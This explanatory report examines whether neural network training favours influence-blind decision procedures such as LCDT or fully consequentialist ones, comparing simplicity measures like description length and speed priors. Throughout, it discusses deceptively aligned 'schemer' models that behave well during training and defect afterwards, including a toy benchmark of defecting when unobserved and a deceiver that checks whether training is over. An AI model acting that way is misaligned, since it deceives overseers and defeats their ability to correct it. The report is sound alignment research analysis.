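# Which measure of simplicity decides whether training favours influence-blind or fully consequentialist decision procedures

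## The two kinds of decision procedure, and why training data may not separate them

A decision procedure is whatever turns a system's information into a choice of action. Decision procedures can differ in which effects of an action they count. A fully consequentialist procedure counts every effect that its model of the world predicts, including effects on people and on the system's own later choices. An influence-blind procedure leaves out some or all of those effects, especially those that occur through other agents. For example, one forecaster of bank failures might publish whatever the balance sheets imply, while another knows that a forecast of failure can start a run on the bank and picks the forecast that will come true once published. Only the second forecaster's procedure counts its own influence, but the two may always publish the same forecasts for a bank if nobody reacts to them.

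The distinction matters in AI safety because a system that considers its influence on the people around it can have reason to manipulate them. A neural network acquires its decision procedure through training, which adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs fit a set of examples. If two procedures give the same outputs on every example, which one the network learns depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. A common argument is that neural networks favour simple solutions and will therefore learn the simpler procedure, but "simple" has several meanings. A procedure that is short to describe may be slow to run or hard to fit into a network of fixed shape.

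### World models and causal decision theory

Both kinds of procedure need a way to make predictions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) defines a world model as a mathematical model of a particular world, real or imaginary, in which some variables correspond to things one can observe. Its starting example is a game with a green die and a red die. In a diagram of the game, the two dice and the score are nodes, and an arrow runs from each die to the score. A program could simulate the game by filling in the nodes in the order of the arrows. Changing one node, for example by painting a six on every side of the red die, makes the diagram describe a different, counterfactual world.

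To turn such a diagram into a model of a choice, one adds a decision node for the agent's action and a utility node for what the agent is trying to maximise. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent sets the decision node to each available action in turn, follows the arrows forward, averages the resulting utility over whatever is uncertain, and takes the action with the highest average. This is the action a that maximises the sum over outcomes o of P(o | do(a)) · U(o), where "do(a)" means that the action is set from outside rather than observed. With an accurate world model, CDT counts every causal effect of the action, whether on a thermostat or a person, so for present purposes it is fully consequentialist.

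### LCDT, or how to cut a person out of a plan

The most precise influence-blind procedure in the literature is "Lonely CDT", a modification of causal decision theory (CDT) proposed in a forum post, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Hubinger and Shimi, 2021).

1. Start from a causal graph in which tags mark certain nodes as the decisions of agents.
2. Find every path from the planner's own action to another such decision, the planner's own later decisions included, and delete the last link of the path, the arrow that enters the decision.
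3. Fill the gap. The decision node has lost an input, so replace it by its average under a fixed prior π over the planner's own action: P′(h) = Σ π(a′) · P(h | a′), summed over the actions a′.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected utility in the cut graph, as CDT would.

Suppose a person opens a door with probability 0.9 if asked and 0.1 if not, and the prior gives asking and silence even odds. A CDT planner that wants the door open asks. After LCDT's cut, the door opens with probability 0.5 whatever the planner does, so asking and silence score the same, and any penalty for asking makes the LCDT planner stay silent. All other causal links stay in place, so an LCDT planner with a working arm could still push the door. The cut applies only at the moment of decision. Between decisions, the world model keeps the true links and continues to learn about them, so an influence-blind planner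 and a fully consequentialist one can share a world model.

Hubinger and Shimi test the idea on small decision problems, of which Iterated Imitation is the most telling. An agent plays n rounds and in each tries to match a human's choice between two actions. In every round but the last, the agent knows what the human will do, and a match is worth 1 point. A match in the last round is worth 2n. If the agent has missed every earlier round, the human copies the agent's final action; otherwise the human picks at random. An agent that always tries to match scores n − 1 in the early rounds and on average n in the last, for a total of 2n − 1. An agent that deliberately misses every early round is guaranteed 2n. With n = 5, the totals are 9 and 10. Missing only some of the early rounds is worse than either strategy, because each miss loses a point and one early match is enough to make the human pick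 at random.

CDT follows the arrows from its early misses to the human's last choice, so it misses on purpose. LCDT deletes those arrows and the ones into its own later decisions. The only effect of an early action it still counts is the point at stake in that round, so it matches the human. Both agents have the same goal, to match the human as often and as profitably as possible, so CDT's early errors come entirely from counting its influence.

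Another benchmark is a toy version of a system that behaves well until nobody is watching. The agent passes through N training nodes, where an overseer checks it, and then M deployment nodes without an overseer. It cannot tell which node it is at. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the run, while cooperating earns nothing and moves the agent on. In deployment, defecting earns 4 and cooperating to the end earns nothing. With one node of each kind, an agent that defects with probability p earns p + 4p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 5/8. The post gives the probability as 1/3, which is the answer to the older puzzle it adapts (the absent-minded driver, with payoffs of 0, 4 and 1) and does not fit the payoffs it states. Its conclusion still holds with the correct figure: a CDT agent mixes, so it will sometimes cooperate under oversight and defect afterwards. LCDT cuts the link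 to the overseer, so only the deployment payoff depends on the agent's choice, and the agent always defects. This is the intended result, because people can catch and correct an agent that defects in front of the overseer. In the discussion under the post, Hubinger described the aim as an agent that defects in deployment if and only if it defects in training.

A serious drawback of LCDT is that cutting the causal link from the agent's decision to other agents rules out ordinary requests as well as manipulation. Hubinger and Shimi concede that an LCDT agent cannot even ask a human to open a door for it. If a person reads the agent's answer and then approves or disapproves, every answer scores the same in the cut model. If a formula compares the answer with the wanted one directly, there is no link to cut and LCDT does as well as CDT. Holtman commented that in reinforcement learning, when the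 reward comes from a human in the environment, any random policy does equally well in the cut model, and the agent stops responding to its reward.

The post defends LCDT by arguing that one useful task, imitation, requires no influence over anybody. Its preferred target for imitation is HCH, an idealised process in which a person answers a question with the help of simulated copies, who may consult copies of their own. LCDT even has an advantage over CDT here. If an agent can modify itself, including its internal model of HCH, CDT gives it a reason to make that model always return the same, easily matched answer. LCDT does not, because it cuts the links that would make the change useful.

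### The kite

Joe Collman, another participant in the discussion, asked what the cut does to the planner's predictions. Suppose a person is flying a kite, and the planner can either remark on the lovely day or burn the kite. The person can move the kite left, move it right, or gesticulate angrily. If the prior gives burning a probability of 10%, averaging leaves the person a 90% chance of having a kite to move, and the cut freezes that figure. When the planner scores "burn", the arrow from the action to the kite remains because it passes through no agent, so the model predicts ashes. But the person's decision node still uses the 90% figure. The model must therefore either treat burning as having no effect or predict both that the kite is almost surely gone and that the person is very probably flying it. Collman thought the problem was general, because almost any action with consequences changes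 what some agent can do later, so a planner that consistently modelled itself as influencing no agent would have to model itself as influencing nothing.

Hubinger accepted the incoherence but replied that it arises only at the moment of decision, so the agent can still learn an accurate world model and simulate HCH without deceiving anyone. Collman raised a worse case, in which an agent deletes itself to free disk space because it treats its future self's output as already fixed. Hubinger answered that LCDT is meant only to produce an agent that never deceives, which is a weaker goal than producing a good agent. He added that an agent inclined to delete itself will do so in training, where people can see the problem and correct it.

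Holtman's reading was milder. A causal model always returns some score for an action, however odd the world it describes; in this case he pictured a person miming with an invisible kite. He worried that a bad enough model yields bad decisions. He also classed LCDT as a counterfactual planner, meaning an agent that builds an edited world model, works out the best action there, and performs that action in the real world. LCDT edits the model by deleting arrows. In the planning world, Holtman's own designs mostly change the software in the agent's own computer and leave the physical world as it was. He considers the result more coherent than LCDT's.

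The kite objection is weaker for some tasks than for others as an argument about what training selects. If a system only reproduces records of past human behaviour, its outputs don't alter anyone's options, so the contradiction never produces a wrong answer and training doesn't penalise it. The contradiction does lower performance when the system acts among people.

### Degrees and kinds of blindness

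LCDT is less blind to influence than its name suggests. It cuts the causal arrows from the planner's action to other agents' decisions, but keeps the arrows to the results of those decisions. In Collman's example, the planner expects somebody to press button B and rewires the buttons so that B does what A used to do. The planner has not influenced the choice, but it still controls the result. Shimi replied that this is open misbehaviour rather than deception, since the planner has no reason to hide the rewiring from people it does not model itself as affecting. Collman was only partly satisfied, because the planner has no reason to reveal the rewiring either.

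LCDT also depends on which parts of the world model are tagged as agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of mechanisms, none of which counts as an agent, LCDT has no links to cut and will manipulate the mechanisms. So a link-cutting planner needs a test for agency, either its own or the world model's, which a planner that cuts no links doesn't have to apply. The post also describes a graded version, LCDT[N], which cuts a path only after it has passed through N decisions. LCDT[0] is the same as LCDT, and LCDT[N] approaches CDT as N grows. The early errors in Iterated Imitation return even at N = 1.

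LCDT also doesn't rule out long plans. It can take the first step towards a paperclip factory, provided that no agent stands between the step and the factory and that its prior makes it likely enough to carry on later. This distinguishes it from time-limited myopia, although discussions often group the two. *How complex are myopic imitators* (Hebbar, 2022) defines a time-limited myopic agent as one with a discount rate of zero, which cares only about immediate properties of its next action, such as the immediate reward. The paper leaves open whether LCDT is myopic in this sense, but the factory example suggests that it is not. An agent can also be myopic in this sense without being blind to its influence on other agents. If it cares only about the approval its next answer receives, it has a reason to flatter the person approving, because flattery works at once.

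A system may also be blind to its influence because it never searches over consequences. Hebbar describes a network whose world model includes a learned function for predicting how a human responds in a given situation. To imitate a person, the network calls this function and outputs the result. It never compares the outcomes of its own possible actions, so its influence plays no part in choosing the output. The person it predicts may still plan years ahead. For systems that do generate and select candidate outputs, Hebbar applies the test at "decision points", the selection steps whose choice could become the final output. The system counts as myopic if all of these steps are myopic, regardless of what its model of the human computes. On this account, myopia is a property of the internal algorithm, and one cannot determine it from the outputs.

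### Four candidates for one task

Suppose a system is trained to imitate a human from fixed records. Each record pairs a situation with the person's action, and training scores the system on whether its output matches that action. Throughout, we will consider four candidate procedures that share one world model, which includes a good model of the person.

| Candidate | Searches over its own actions | Links from its action to agents | Goal |
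|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imitator | No | Play no part | None beyond the output rule |
| Link-cutting planner | Yes | Cut, as in LCDT | Match the human |
| Same-goal full planner | Yes | Intact | Match the human |
| Other-goal full planner | Yes | Intact | Something else, which imitation serves during training |

The direct imitator outputs the response that is most likely under the world model. The link-cutting planner and the same-goal full planner both search for the action with the best chance of a match. On fixed records, their searches must give the same result because the person responded before the system produced anything. No arrow runs from the system's action to the response, so P(h | a) = P(h) for every a. The link-cutting planner averages over its prior on actions, but averaging a constant doesn't change it, so Σ π(a′) · P(h) = P(h). Both planners therefore pick the most likely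 response, which the direct imitator outputs without a search. In the post's simplest benchmark, which has the same form, a human takes action b three times in four, and both CDT and LCDT choose b.

The other-goal full planner reaches the same outputs through a longer chain of reasoning. It might have a goal that it can pursue only after deployment, and predict that training would overwrite that goal if it imitated poorly. So it imitates because of how its outputs affect its own future. Even when the records are fixed, outputs have this one channel of influence, because they change the training update, which changes later behaviour. The same-goal full planner also models this channel but gains nothing from using it, because no output can change the records.

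The candidates can choose different outputs once the human can react to them. Suppose the system drafts replies for an office manager, and its goal is still to match what the manager finally writes, but the manager now reads the draft first. Without a draft, the manager would send reply A 60% of the time and reply B 40%. The manager would never think of reply C, but would adopt it 95% of the time if it appeared as the draft. The direct imitator outputs A, because that is what the manager would most likely write unprompted. The same-goal full planner outputs C, because C gives a 95% chance of a match. The link-cutting planner averages the manager's responses over its prior on drafts. If that prior gives C a probability of 1%, the averaged model predicts that the manager will write C about 1% of the time and A about 59%, so the planner outputs A.

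That last step depends on the prior. If the prior had given C a probability of 99%, the averaged manager would write C about 94% of the time, and the link-cutting planner would also output C, exerting influence even though it is blind to it. Hubinger and Shimi say that the prior makes no difference in their benchmark problems, but accept that it does elsewhere. Holtman, in the discussion, treated it as an open design parameter. A full account of what a network must learn to be a link-cutting planner has to include where this prior comes from.

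What the other-goal full planner would do with the manager depends on its goal, and much of the literature does not separate the effect of a model's goal from the effect of influence-blindness. The usual comparison is between an "aligned" or "myopic" model and a "deceptively aligned" one, which behaves well in training for the sake of some other end. Hebbar, for instance, asks whether myopic imitators are simpler than their deceptively aligned competitors. In the terms used here, that mostly compares the direct imitator with the other-goal full planner, which differ in whether they search, whether they take their influence into account, and what goal they have. Any of these differences may be the reason one is simpler than the other. The link-cutting planner and the same-goal full planner differ only in influence-blindness, so comparing them isolates its effect, while comparing the two full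 planners isolates the effect of the goal.

A planner with a goal other than the intended one usually survives training only if it is influence-aware. The benefit of imitating comes through the planner's own later decisions, and LCDT deletes the arrows into those decisions. An LCDT planner with another goal would therefore have no motive to imitate, unless imitation served its goal by a route without agents. Without that motive, it would fit the records badly and training would discard it. Influence-awareness also survives training with the intended goal, and Iterated Imitation shows that it can cause trouble in that case too.

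These four procedures are idealisations. Hebbar says that current deep learning systems look more like circuits and interpolation than like tidy programs with a separate world model, and a real network might mix the procedures or use different ones on different inputs. The underdetermination does not depend on the procedures being tidy, because a score computed from outputs on fixed records is the same for any two procedures that agree on those records. Adding more records of the same kind does not distinguish them, but training in which people do react to the system could.

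When training data do not separate the two kinds of procedure, simplicity is the usual candidate for breaking the tie, and researchers have measured it in several ways. Description length is the number of bits in the shortest program that implements a procedure in a chosen programming language. A speed prior penalises a program's running time as well as its length. Circuit size is the number of gates in a circuit that computes the procedure, and circuit depth is the length of the longest chain of gates that must run in sequence. Parameter-space volume is the probability that randomly drawn network weights implement a given function. The local learning coefficient measures how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks around a solution, with lower values for simpler solutions. Hebbar chose description length for the analysis but considered it an open question which measure deep networks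 implicitly follow.

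## Description length: which procedure is shorter to write down

The description length of a neural network's procedure is the number of bits in the shortest ordinary code that carries out the same procedure. Carlsmith calls this measure "re-writing simplicity" in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power later. It is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program that is still running might eventually print the string and halt. In practice, people estimate description length by adding up the lengths of the parts a program would need. This gives only an upper limit, since another program might be shorter.

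A simplicity prior gives a program of k bits the weight 2^(−k), which is the chance of writing it by flipping a coin k times. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program 20 bits shorter than another is favoured by about a million to one. In a 2022 analysis of myopic imitators, Hebbar derives the same rule from the chance that a given string of k bits appears somewhere in a random string of N bits. That chance is roughly N · 2^(−k), provided that 2^k is much larger than N. N cancels when comparing two procedures, so only the difference in length matters. Hebbar offers this as a rough analogy that may not hold for real networks.

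The rewritten program has to keep the network's steps as well as its outputs. The four candidate procedures all give the same outputs on fixed records of human behaviour, so the shortest program that reproduced only those outputs would be the same for all four. Their description lengths differ because some of them contain a search over actions and one also contains a cut.

Length also depends on the programming language, within limits set by the invariance theorem. Let K_A(f) and K_B(f) be the lengths of the shortest programs for procedure f in languages A and B. If both languages are general-purpose, any B program can run in A with an interpreter for B placed in front of it. So K_A(f) ≤ K_B(f) + c, where c is the length of the interpreter. Theorists often ignore c because it is the same for every procedure. Carlsmith is unsure whether one can ignore it when comparing AI models.

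All four candidates share a world model, which is by far the longest part of each. Its length therefore cancels, and the comparison depends only on the much shorter instructions for using it.

### What it costs to cut the links

One argument for full consequentialism does not depend on goals. The link-cutting planner can be built from a full planner with the same goal by adding instructions for finding the agents in the world model and making LCDT's cut. These instructions make its program longer than the full planner's, unless some quite different program does the same job more briefly.

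Hubinger accepts that the extra length is a weakness. Writing as evhub (2021) in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, he said LCDT was less natural than he would like because specifying what an agent is takes "a bunch of bits".

The number of bits needed to specify an influence-blind planner depends on what its world model already contains. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* raises the possibility that a world model will tag agents by default, especially in a language model, which has to reproduce many texts that use the concept of agency. The planner would then need only a reference to that concept. Holtman pointed out in the comments that many world models use a single node for a large part of the environment, including people, vases and conveyor belts. A planner with such a model would need further instructions to separate out the people before it could cut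 any links.

Symmetric CDT, a cruder procedure that Hubinger and Shimi also considered, might be shorter to write down. It cuts the links between all agents, so it does not need to single out the paths that start from the planner's own action. But it cannot predict people who respond to one another. Hubinger and Shimi rejected it because it would fail to model HCH, the idealised process in which a person consults simulated copies of themselves. It would make similar mistakes on records of ordinary conversation, and training would penalise those mistakes.

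A network might not need the cutting instructions if it never learned the links, and an objection from a commenter on the LCDT post bears on this possibility. The commenter argued that reasoning good enough to build a causal world model would also reveal that a link belongs wherever LCDT has removed one. Hubinger replied that an LCDT agent should know that the links exist and simply not care about them when it decides. Showing that the agent would abandon LCDT requires showing that LCDT itself recommends the change, and an LCDT agent never expects a change to itself to achieve anything. Shimi added that the agent decides from a truncated graph, which lacks the information needed to notice that anything is missing.

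These replies apply to an agent that might reason its way out of LCDT, but not to training, because the training algorithm does not use LCDT to choose its updates. The network's world model must include the links from its actions to people, or it would mispredict them whenever they respond to something it does. The planner therefore needs a separate instruction to cut those links at each decision, which makes the program longer. If deleting that instruction leaves the fit to the records unchanged, a bias towards short programs favours deleting it.

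### The dispute over whether myopia is natural

Hubinger's 2021 post outlined a plan for making AI safe within existing machine learning. The plan's first step was to describe a simple, natural class of agents that could do everything people want from advanced AI but would never have a reason to deceive. His candidate was a myopic agent, for instance one that cares only about whether its next action matches what HCH would do. Much of the discussion under the post was about whether such an agent is natural.

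Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher whose pessimism had prompted the post, objected that designing something like a nanotechnological system is far-sighted work, whatever the designer's internal parts look like. The commenter TekhneMakre argued that a system has to reason about distant consequences to imitate a planner, which makes it very close to a system that pursues distant consequences of its own. Richard Ngo asked why a network trained to imitate HCH would not simply adopt HCH's long-term goals, since it already has to do HCH's long-term planning.

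Hubinger agreed with Ngo that training on imitation alone would most likely produce a model with the wrong goal. But his plan also included other steps, such as using tools that inspect a model's internals to guide early training towards a myopic agent. He said that for those steps to work, myopia only had to take few enough bits to describe, and did not have to be the most natural result of training. That standard is reasonable when people guide training. Without such guidance, a simplicity prior favours whichever procedure is shortest, so a fairly short description is not sufficient to favour the link-cutting planner.

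The objections to Hubinger don't really address length either, since a procedure may be a small change away from a dangerous one and still be shorter. Nobody in the exchange counted bits, but Hubinger did propose an upper limit on the complexity of specifying myopia. He argued that LCDT reduces it to the complexity of specifying agency, and he expected to find much better upper limits.

Hubinger preferred to give the agent a goal about its own output instead of the state of the world. This requires defining where the agent ends and the world begins, which he called a Cartesian boundary and thought would be easy to specify with a good world model. For agents that build successors to themselves, he still relied on drawing the boundary so that it excludes other agents, as LCDT does. A goal about outputs does not by itself make an agent influence-blind. The same-goal full planner has only the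 goal of matching the human, and it will still steer a person who reacts to what it writes.

### Short goals

Another argument for full consequentialism concerns the length of a planner's goal. In 2022 Hubinger compared models by adding up the lengths of their world model, optimisation procedure and goal. As Carlsmith explains the comparison, the different kinds of model share a world model and optimisation procedure, so only their goals make them differ in length. A planner that pursues what its trainers specified must contain that goal, however complicated it is. A planner that behaves well in training for an ulterior reason can have any of a vast range of goals, because so many goals give it a reason to get through training unchanged. Selection for short programs can then pick the shortest of these.

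Carlsmith calls the second sort of planner a "schemer". It corresponds to the other-goal full planner here, and the model that pursues the specified goal corresponds to the same-goal full planner. Both planners take their own influence into account, so the argument is a reason to expect one fully consequentialist procedure over another. It supports full consequentialism over influence-blindness only if the length saved on the goal also makes the other-goal planner shorter than the direct imitator, which stores no goal.

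To estimate the size of the saving, Carlsmith starts with how many parameters (adjustable weights) a model needs to represent a complicated concept at all. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to represent what its trainers want. All the models therefore need the concept in their world model, and the saving is only the extra parameters needed to turn it into a goal.

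Hubinger pictures this step as a pointer, an instruction of the form "go for that" which refers to part of the world model. A pointer to a complicated concept is not obviously longer than a pointer to a simple one. In a toy example from Carlsmith, a model stores its concepts in a numbered database with the simple ones first. Pleasure might be at position 15, and wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, at position 125,355. Written in binary, these numbers take 4 and 17 bits. But even a model with 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, could give each one a 50-bit number. A goal with a pointer of average length would then need at most about 50 bits more than the goal with the shortest pointer. At one parameter per bit, this is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model, and Carlsmith concludes that the advantage may be very small.

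Under the weight 2^(−length), however, the same 50 bits give odds of about a million billion to one, and even the 13 bits between pleasure and wabi-sabi give odds of 8,192 to one. The disagreement is over how strongly training selects for short programs. The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing for any such selection is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses, but freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion would help very little. He declines to assume that training picks models with a probability proportional to their simplicity, an assumption that would make small differences in length decisive.

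Under that assumption, if the simplest long-term goal were "maximise hydrogen", a strong enough preference for simplicity would produce a hydrogen-maximiser even from training entirely on collecting gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this would happen. One could reply that goals become simpler to point at when they matter during training, but that would make the specified goal simpler to point at too. The assumption also conflicts with the motive for scheming. A schemer plays along in training so that its goal survives, but if training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, a model whose goal is not already the simplest gains nothing by playing along.

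For imitation, the reduction in description length may be modest even if these doubts are set aside. Carlsmith reports that Hubinger and several co-authors judged minimising next-word prediction error to be about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. Matching a person's recorded action is a similar goal. Carlsmith also questions whether the optimisation procedure takes the same length to describe for every model. A schemer has to reason about why good performance serves its ends and when to stop cooperating, which may require additional machinery.

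### Calling a model of the human

The best case for influence-blindness on this measure is that a procedure without a search needs very few instructions. The direct imitator only has to call the world model's function for predicting people and specify the person and situation. Any network that models the world well will already contain such a function, so the imitator doesn't have to build one.

Hebbar's attempt to compare lengths rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the trained network approximates a program with reusable functions and contains an interpreter that runs instructions written in the network's own internal vocabulary. Pretraining, the initial training on a large and varied body of data, is assumed to leave a world model made of such functions. Fine-tuning, the later training on a particular task, then keeps these functions without penalty and adds a short algorithm that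 uses them. It also assumes that training picks at random among the algorithms that fit the task perfectly, with odds that depend only on length, and that the cap on running time is generous enough for every algorithm under comparison to meet.

The length of the added algorithm then depends mainly on the names of the functions and concepts it uses. An efficient code gives short names to common items, as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. Hebbar therefore sets the length of a name at −log2(uses of the name / uses of all names), counting uses inside the network's program. A function that accounts for one name in 1,024 takes 10 bits to name, and one that appears half as often takes 11. A better code also takes context into account and gives each name a length of −log2 P(name | preceding names). For instance, a number is likely after a plus sign, so naming a number there takes fewer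 bits.

Mistakes also make an algorithm's description longer, because Hebbar brings each algorithm to zero error by adding a list of corrections for the records it gets wrong. If there were a thousand records and four possible actions, for example, identifying each wrong record would take about 10 bits and giving the right action just under 2, so ten mistakes would add roughly 120 bits. Hebbar does not let the algorithm compress this list, because a compact rule for predicting the corrections would be a new algorithm, possibly a deceptive one. For the same reason, making a network use a safe but imperfect function does not guarantee safety, since the network may learn an unsafe function to correct the remaining errors.

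If the four candidates share a world model and give identical outputs, they need the same corrections, which add the same length to each description. The corrections affect the comparison when the candidates differ. For example, if a clerk miscopied what people did, even a perfect model of those people would disagree with the records and need correcting. Hebbar notes that a straightforward human-imitator is sometimes at a disadvantage because it cannot perform a certain "Goodhart-style exploit", which roughly means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was for.

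Under these assumptions, myopic imitators usually have shorter descriptions than their deceptively aligned competitors. Of the two leading imitators, one imitates humans directly and the other predicts the training set. The second generalises terribly in some cases, so a short, myopic procedure is not necessarily a good one. The result favours the direct imitator over the other-goal full planner, but it does not cover the link-cutting planner because Hebbar did not analyse algorithms that explicitly name a decision theory.

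The post gives the method and the main result, but Hebbar put the detailed list of algorithms in a separate document that people can open and simple web crawlers cannot. Under the theory, publishing descriptions of deceptive algorithms could make them shorter to specify and cancel the imitators' advantage. Suppose an algorithm takes 60 bits to specify, using four names of 15 bits each. If people discuss it online under its own name, a network that learns from their discussions may acquire a concept of it. Pointing to that concept takes about 40 bits, even if the algorithm is only one of the trillion most notable things in the world.

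Hebbar's "salience hypothesis" is that the relative lengths of two algorithms depend on how often the training data require the concepts those algorithms use. Hebbar is more doubtful about a stronger version, in which doubling the number of examples that require a concept shortens its name by one bit. This does not follow from the formula, which counts uses within the program, not examples in the data. A thousand similar examples may need no more code than one. Hebbar finds it easier to believe that the name shortens if the new examples use the concept in novel ways.

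Hebbar is "quite confident" that the full set of assumptions does not hold for current deep learning systems, and considers the method more valuable than the particular results. The analysis is evidence about what a strong preference for short programs would favour in a network with reusable functions, but it does not show that real networks have such a preference or such functions.

### A count with invented numbers

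Some made-up description lengths illustrate how the arguments fit together. Suppose that calling the human model takes 32 bits, calling a planner takes 14, stating the goal of matching the human takes 38, and stating some other goal takes 10. Tagging agents takes 12 bits, and cutting the links takes 25. These lengths apply if the world model already contains a planner that other parts of the network can call. If it does not, the network must build one from scratch, which takes 200 bits.

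| Candidate | Parts | Bits if a planner is available | Bits if the planner is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-goal full planner | Planner, other goal | 24 | 210 |
| Direct imitator | Human-model call | 32 | 32 |
| Same-goal full planner | Planner, matching goal | 52 | 238 |
| Link-cutting planner | Planner, matching goal, tagging, cutting | 89 | 275 |

If a planner is already available, the other-goal full planner is the shortest procedure. It is 8 bits shorter than the direct imitator, which gives it odds of 256 to one over the imitator. It needs no instruction to imitate because it works out each time that imitation serves its goal, which saves length but adds running time. If the planner has to be written from scratch, the direct imitator is 178 bits shorter. The two are equally long when the planner takes 22 bits to specify.

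Which case is realistic depends on how networks represent people. People plan, so a good model of them probably includes something that plans. Hebbar suggests that a network might also learn decision theories from text and use them to model other agents. But planning machinery that works only as part of predicting a human would be of little use for the network's own planning.

Other parts of the ranking are more stable. The matching goal has to refer to the human, so it includes something like the 32-bit call, plus 6 bits here for the instruction to match. The same-goal full planner is therefore longer than the direct imitator, however short the planner itself is, and the link-cutting planner is longer still. Making an existing planner influence-blind adds 37 bits, or odds of about 137 billion to one against it. The direct imitator is influence-blind without a search, so it doesn't need those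 bits.

If the world model tagged agents for free, the link-cutting planner would still need 77 bits. If LCDT had become a familiar concept with a 40-bit name, that name could replace the planner call, the tagging and the cutting, and the total would fall to 78 bits. Neither change brings the link-cutting planner close to the same-goal planner's 52 bits. The direct imitator is only 8 bits longer than the other-goal planner. It would be the shorter of the two if the extra reasoning that Carlsmith attributes to schemers took more than 8 bits. The two would be equal if the network's program used the human model 256 times as often, since that would shorten the call from 32 bits to 24.

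### How the choice of language can reverse the ranking

All these totals assume a particular language, and the invariance theorem guarantees that a ranking will hold in another language only when the gaps are large. Suppose procedure f is d bits shorter than procedure g in language B. In language A, f may be longer than it was in B by up to the length of an interpreter for B written in A, and g may be shorter by up to the length of an interpreter for A written in B. The theorem therefore guarantees that f is still shorter than g only if d is greater than the combined length of the two interpreters. An interpreter of just 100 bytes is 800 bits long, whereas the largest gap in the table is 243 bits.

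A small change of language can make the longest procedure the shortest. For example, a new language could run the link-cutting planner when given the single bit 0, and run any program from the old language when given a 1 followed by that program. The link-cutting planner would then be 1 bit long. If a planner is available, the other-goal planner would take 25 bits, the direct imitator 33 and the same-goal planner 53. The new language could express everything the old one could, and no program would be more than one bit longer than before.

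This language is contrived, and one might object that a reasonable language would not have a special symbol for LCDT. Carlsmith uses "simplicity realism" for the view that simplicity is objective and that different measures all track it, if imperfectly. He does not want to assume this view, though he has the impression that different measures often agree. Broad agreement would not be enough to settle this comparison, because the world model has cancelled out and the remaining differences are only a few dozen or a few hundred bits. An interpreter of a few thousand bits is negligible beside a world model of many billions, but it is larger than these differences.

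For a trained network, the relevant language is whatever its architecture and pretraining make easy to express. Hebbar's interpreter is one model of such a language, with the network's learned functions as the vocabulary. In this model, a network that had learned a reusable planner would effectively have a short word for planning, while one that had learned only to predict people would not. Whether planning takes a 14-bit call or 200 bits of new code then depends on the particular network, and finding out means examining the functions it has learned.

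## Running time: which procedure is quicker to execute

A short program can take a long time to run. The other-goal full planner, for instance, saves length by working out on every input that imitation serves its goal, but this reasoning takes time. If training penalises running time as well as length, the ranking may change.

### Schmidhuber's speed prior

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber coined the term "speed prior". His paper *The Speed Prior* (2002) proposes an alternative to Solomonoff's prior, which gives a string of data more weight the shorter the programs that print it. Solomonoff's prior assigns high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. Under the speed prior, the combined probability of all data that no method can compute within t steps is at most inversely proportional to t. In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber motivates this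 with the files on an ordinary computer, most of which take microseconds to compute, while a few take hours and very few take days.

*The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a coin-tossing machine that generates the prior. The machine starts with an allowance of one instruction. When it exceeds its allowance, it tosses a coin. Heads doubles the allowance, and tails ends the run. Each time the machine requires another program bit, it chooses the bit by coin toss and halves the allowance. Each doubling of the running time therefore halves a program's probability, and each extra bit of length divides it by four.

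Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) express this as a formula in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*. In Schmidhuber's version, a program p that runs for t steps contributes 2^(−2|p|)/t to the probability of its output, up to a constant factor, where |p| is its length in bits. One extra bit of length lowers this contribution as much as quadrupling the running time. They also propose a variant with the weight 2^(−|p|)/t, in which an extra bit has the same effect as doubling the running time.

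The difference can change which program is favoured. Suppose one program has 100 bits and runs for 1,024 steps, while another has 105 bits and runs for 8. The variant favours the longer, faster program by a factor of four, whereas Schmidhuber's prior favours the shorter, slower one by a factor of eight.

Both priors assign probabilities to data. The four candidates have the same outputs on fixed records, so only their contributions to the data's probability differ. Schmidhuber proposed his prior to predict data, not to explain what neural networks learn. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), he applied it to the history of the universe and predicted that a short, fast program lies behind apparently random events such as radioactive decay. Training could not use either prior exactly, because neither is computable in polynomial time, as Filan and colleagues show.

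Writers on AI alignment use "speed prior" more loosely, for almost any penalty on computation. Hubinger (2022), in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, applies it to a class of priors that includes various combinations of program length and running time, as well as measures based on circuits. Running time can mean the number of steps on the slowest input or the average over many inputs. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* (2022) calls these the max and average-case speed priors. A max speed prior does not penalise a program for wasting time on easy inputs, but an average-case one does.

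### The speed-plus-simplicity argument

Suppose training rewards a chatbot for good customer service. A planner that wants to do whatever people seem to want can start at once on what this customer wants. A planner that wants to make paperclips must first notice that it cannot make many now but might later, conclude that it should do well in training, and find out what training rewards before it can turn to the customer.

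*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues that a penalty on both length and running time disfavours deceptive planners. The post treats a large network as a short program, and training as a search among programs, with a prior to break ties. It compares an honest planner, which stores a routine for identifying the training goal or a good proxy for it, with a simple deceptive planner, which stores only the simplest possible goal and works out the rest on every input. These are, respectively, the same-goal and other-goal full planners in this report.

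The post also considers a faster kind of deceiver, which stores both goals and a test for whether training is over, such as whether anyone has published the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large to factor at present. This deceiver is longer than the honest planner because it contains a second goal and a test, and slower because it has to run the test. A prior that penalises length and time therefore never favours it over the honest one, however it weights the two penalties.

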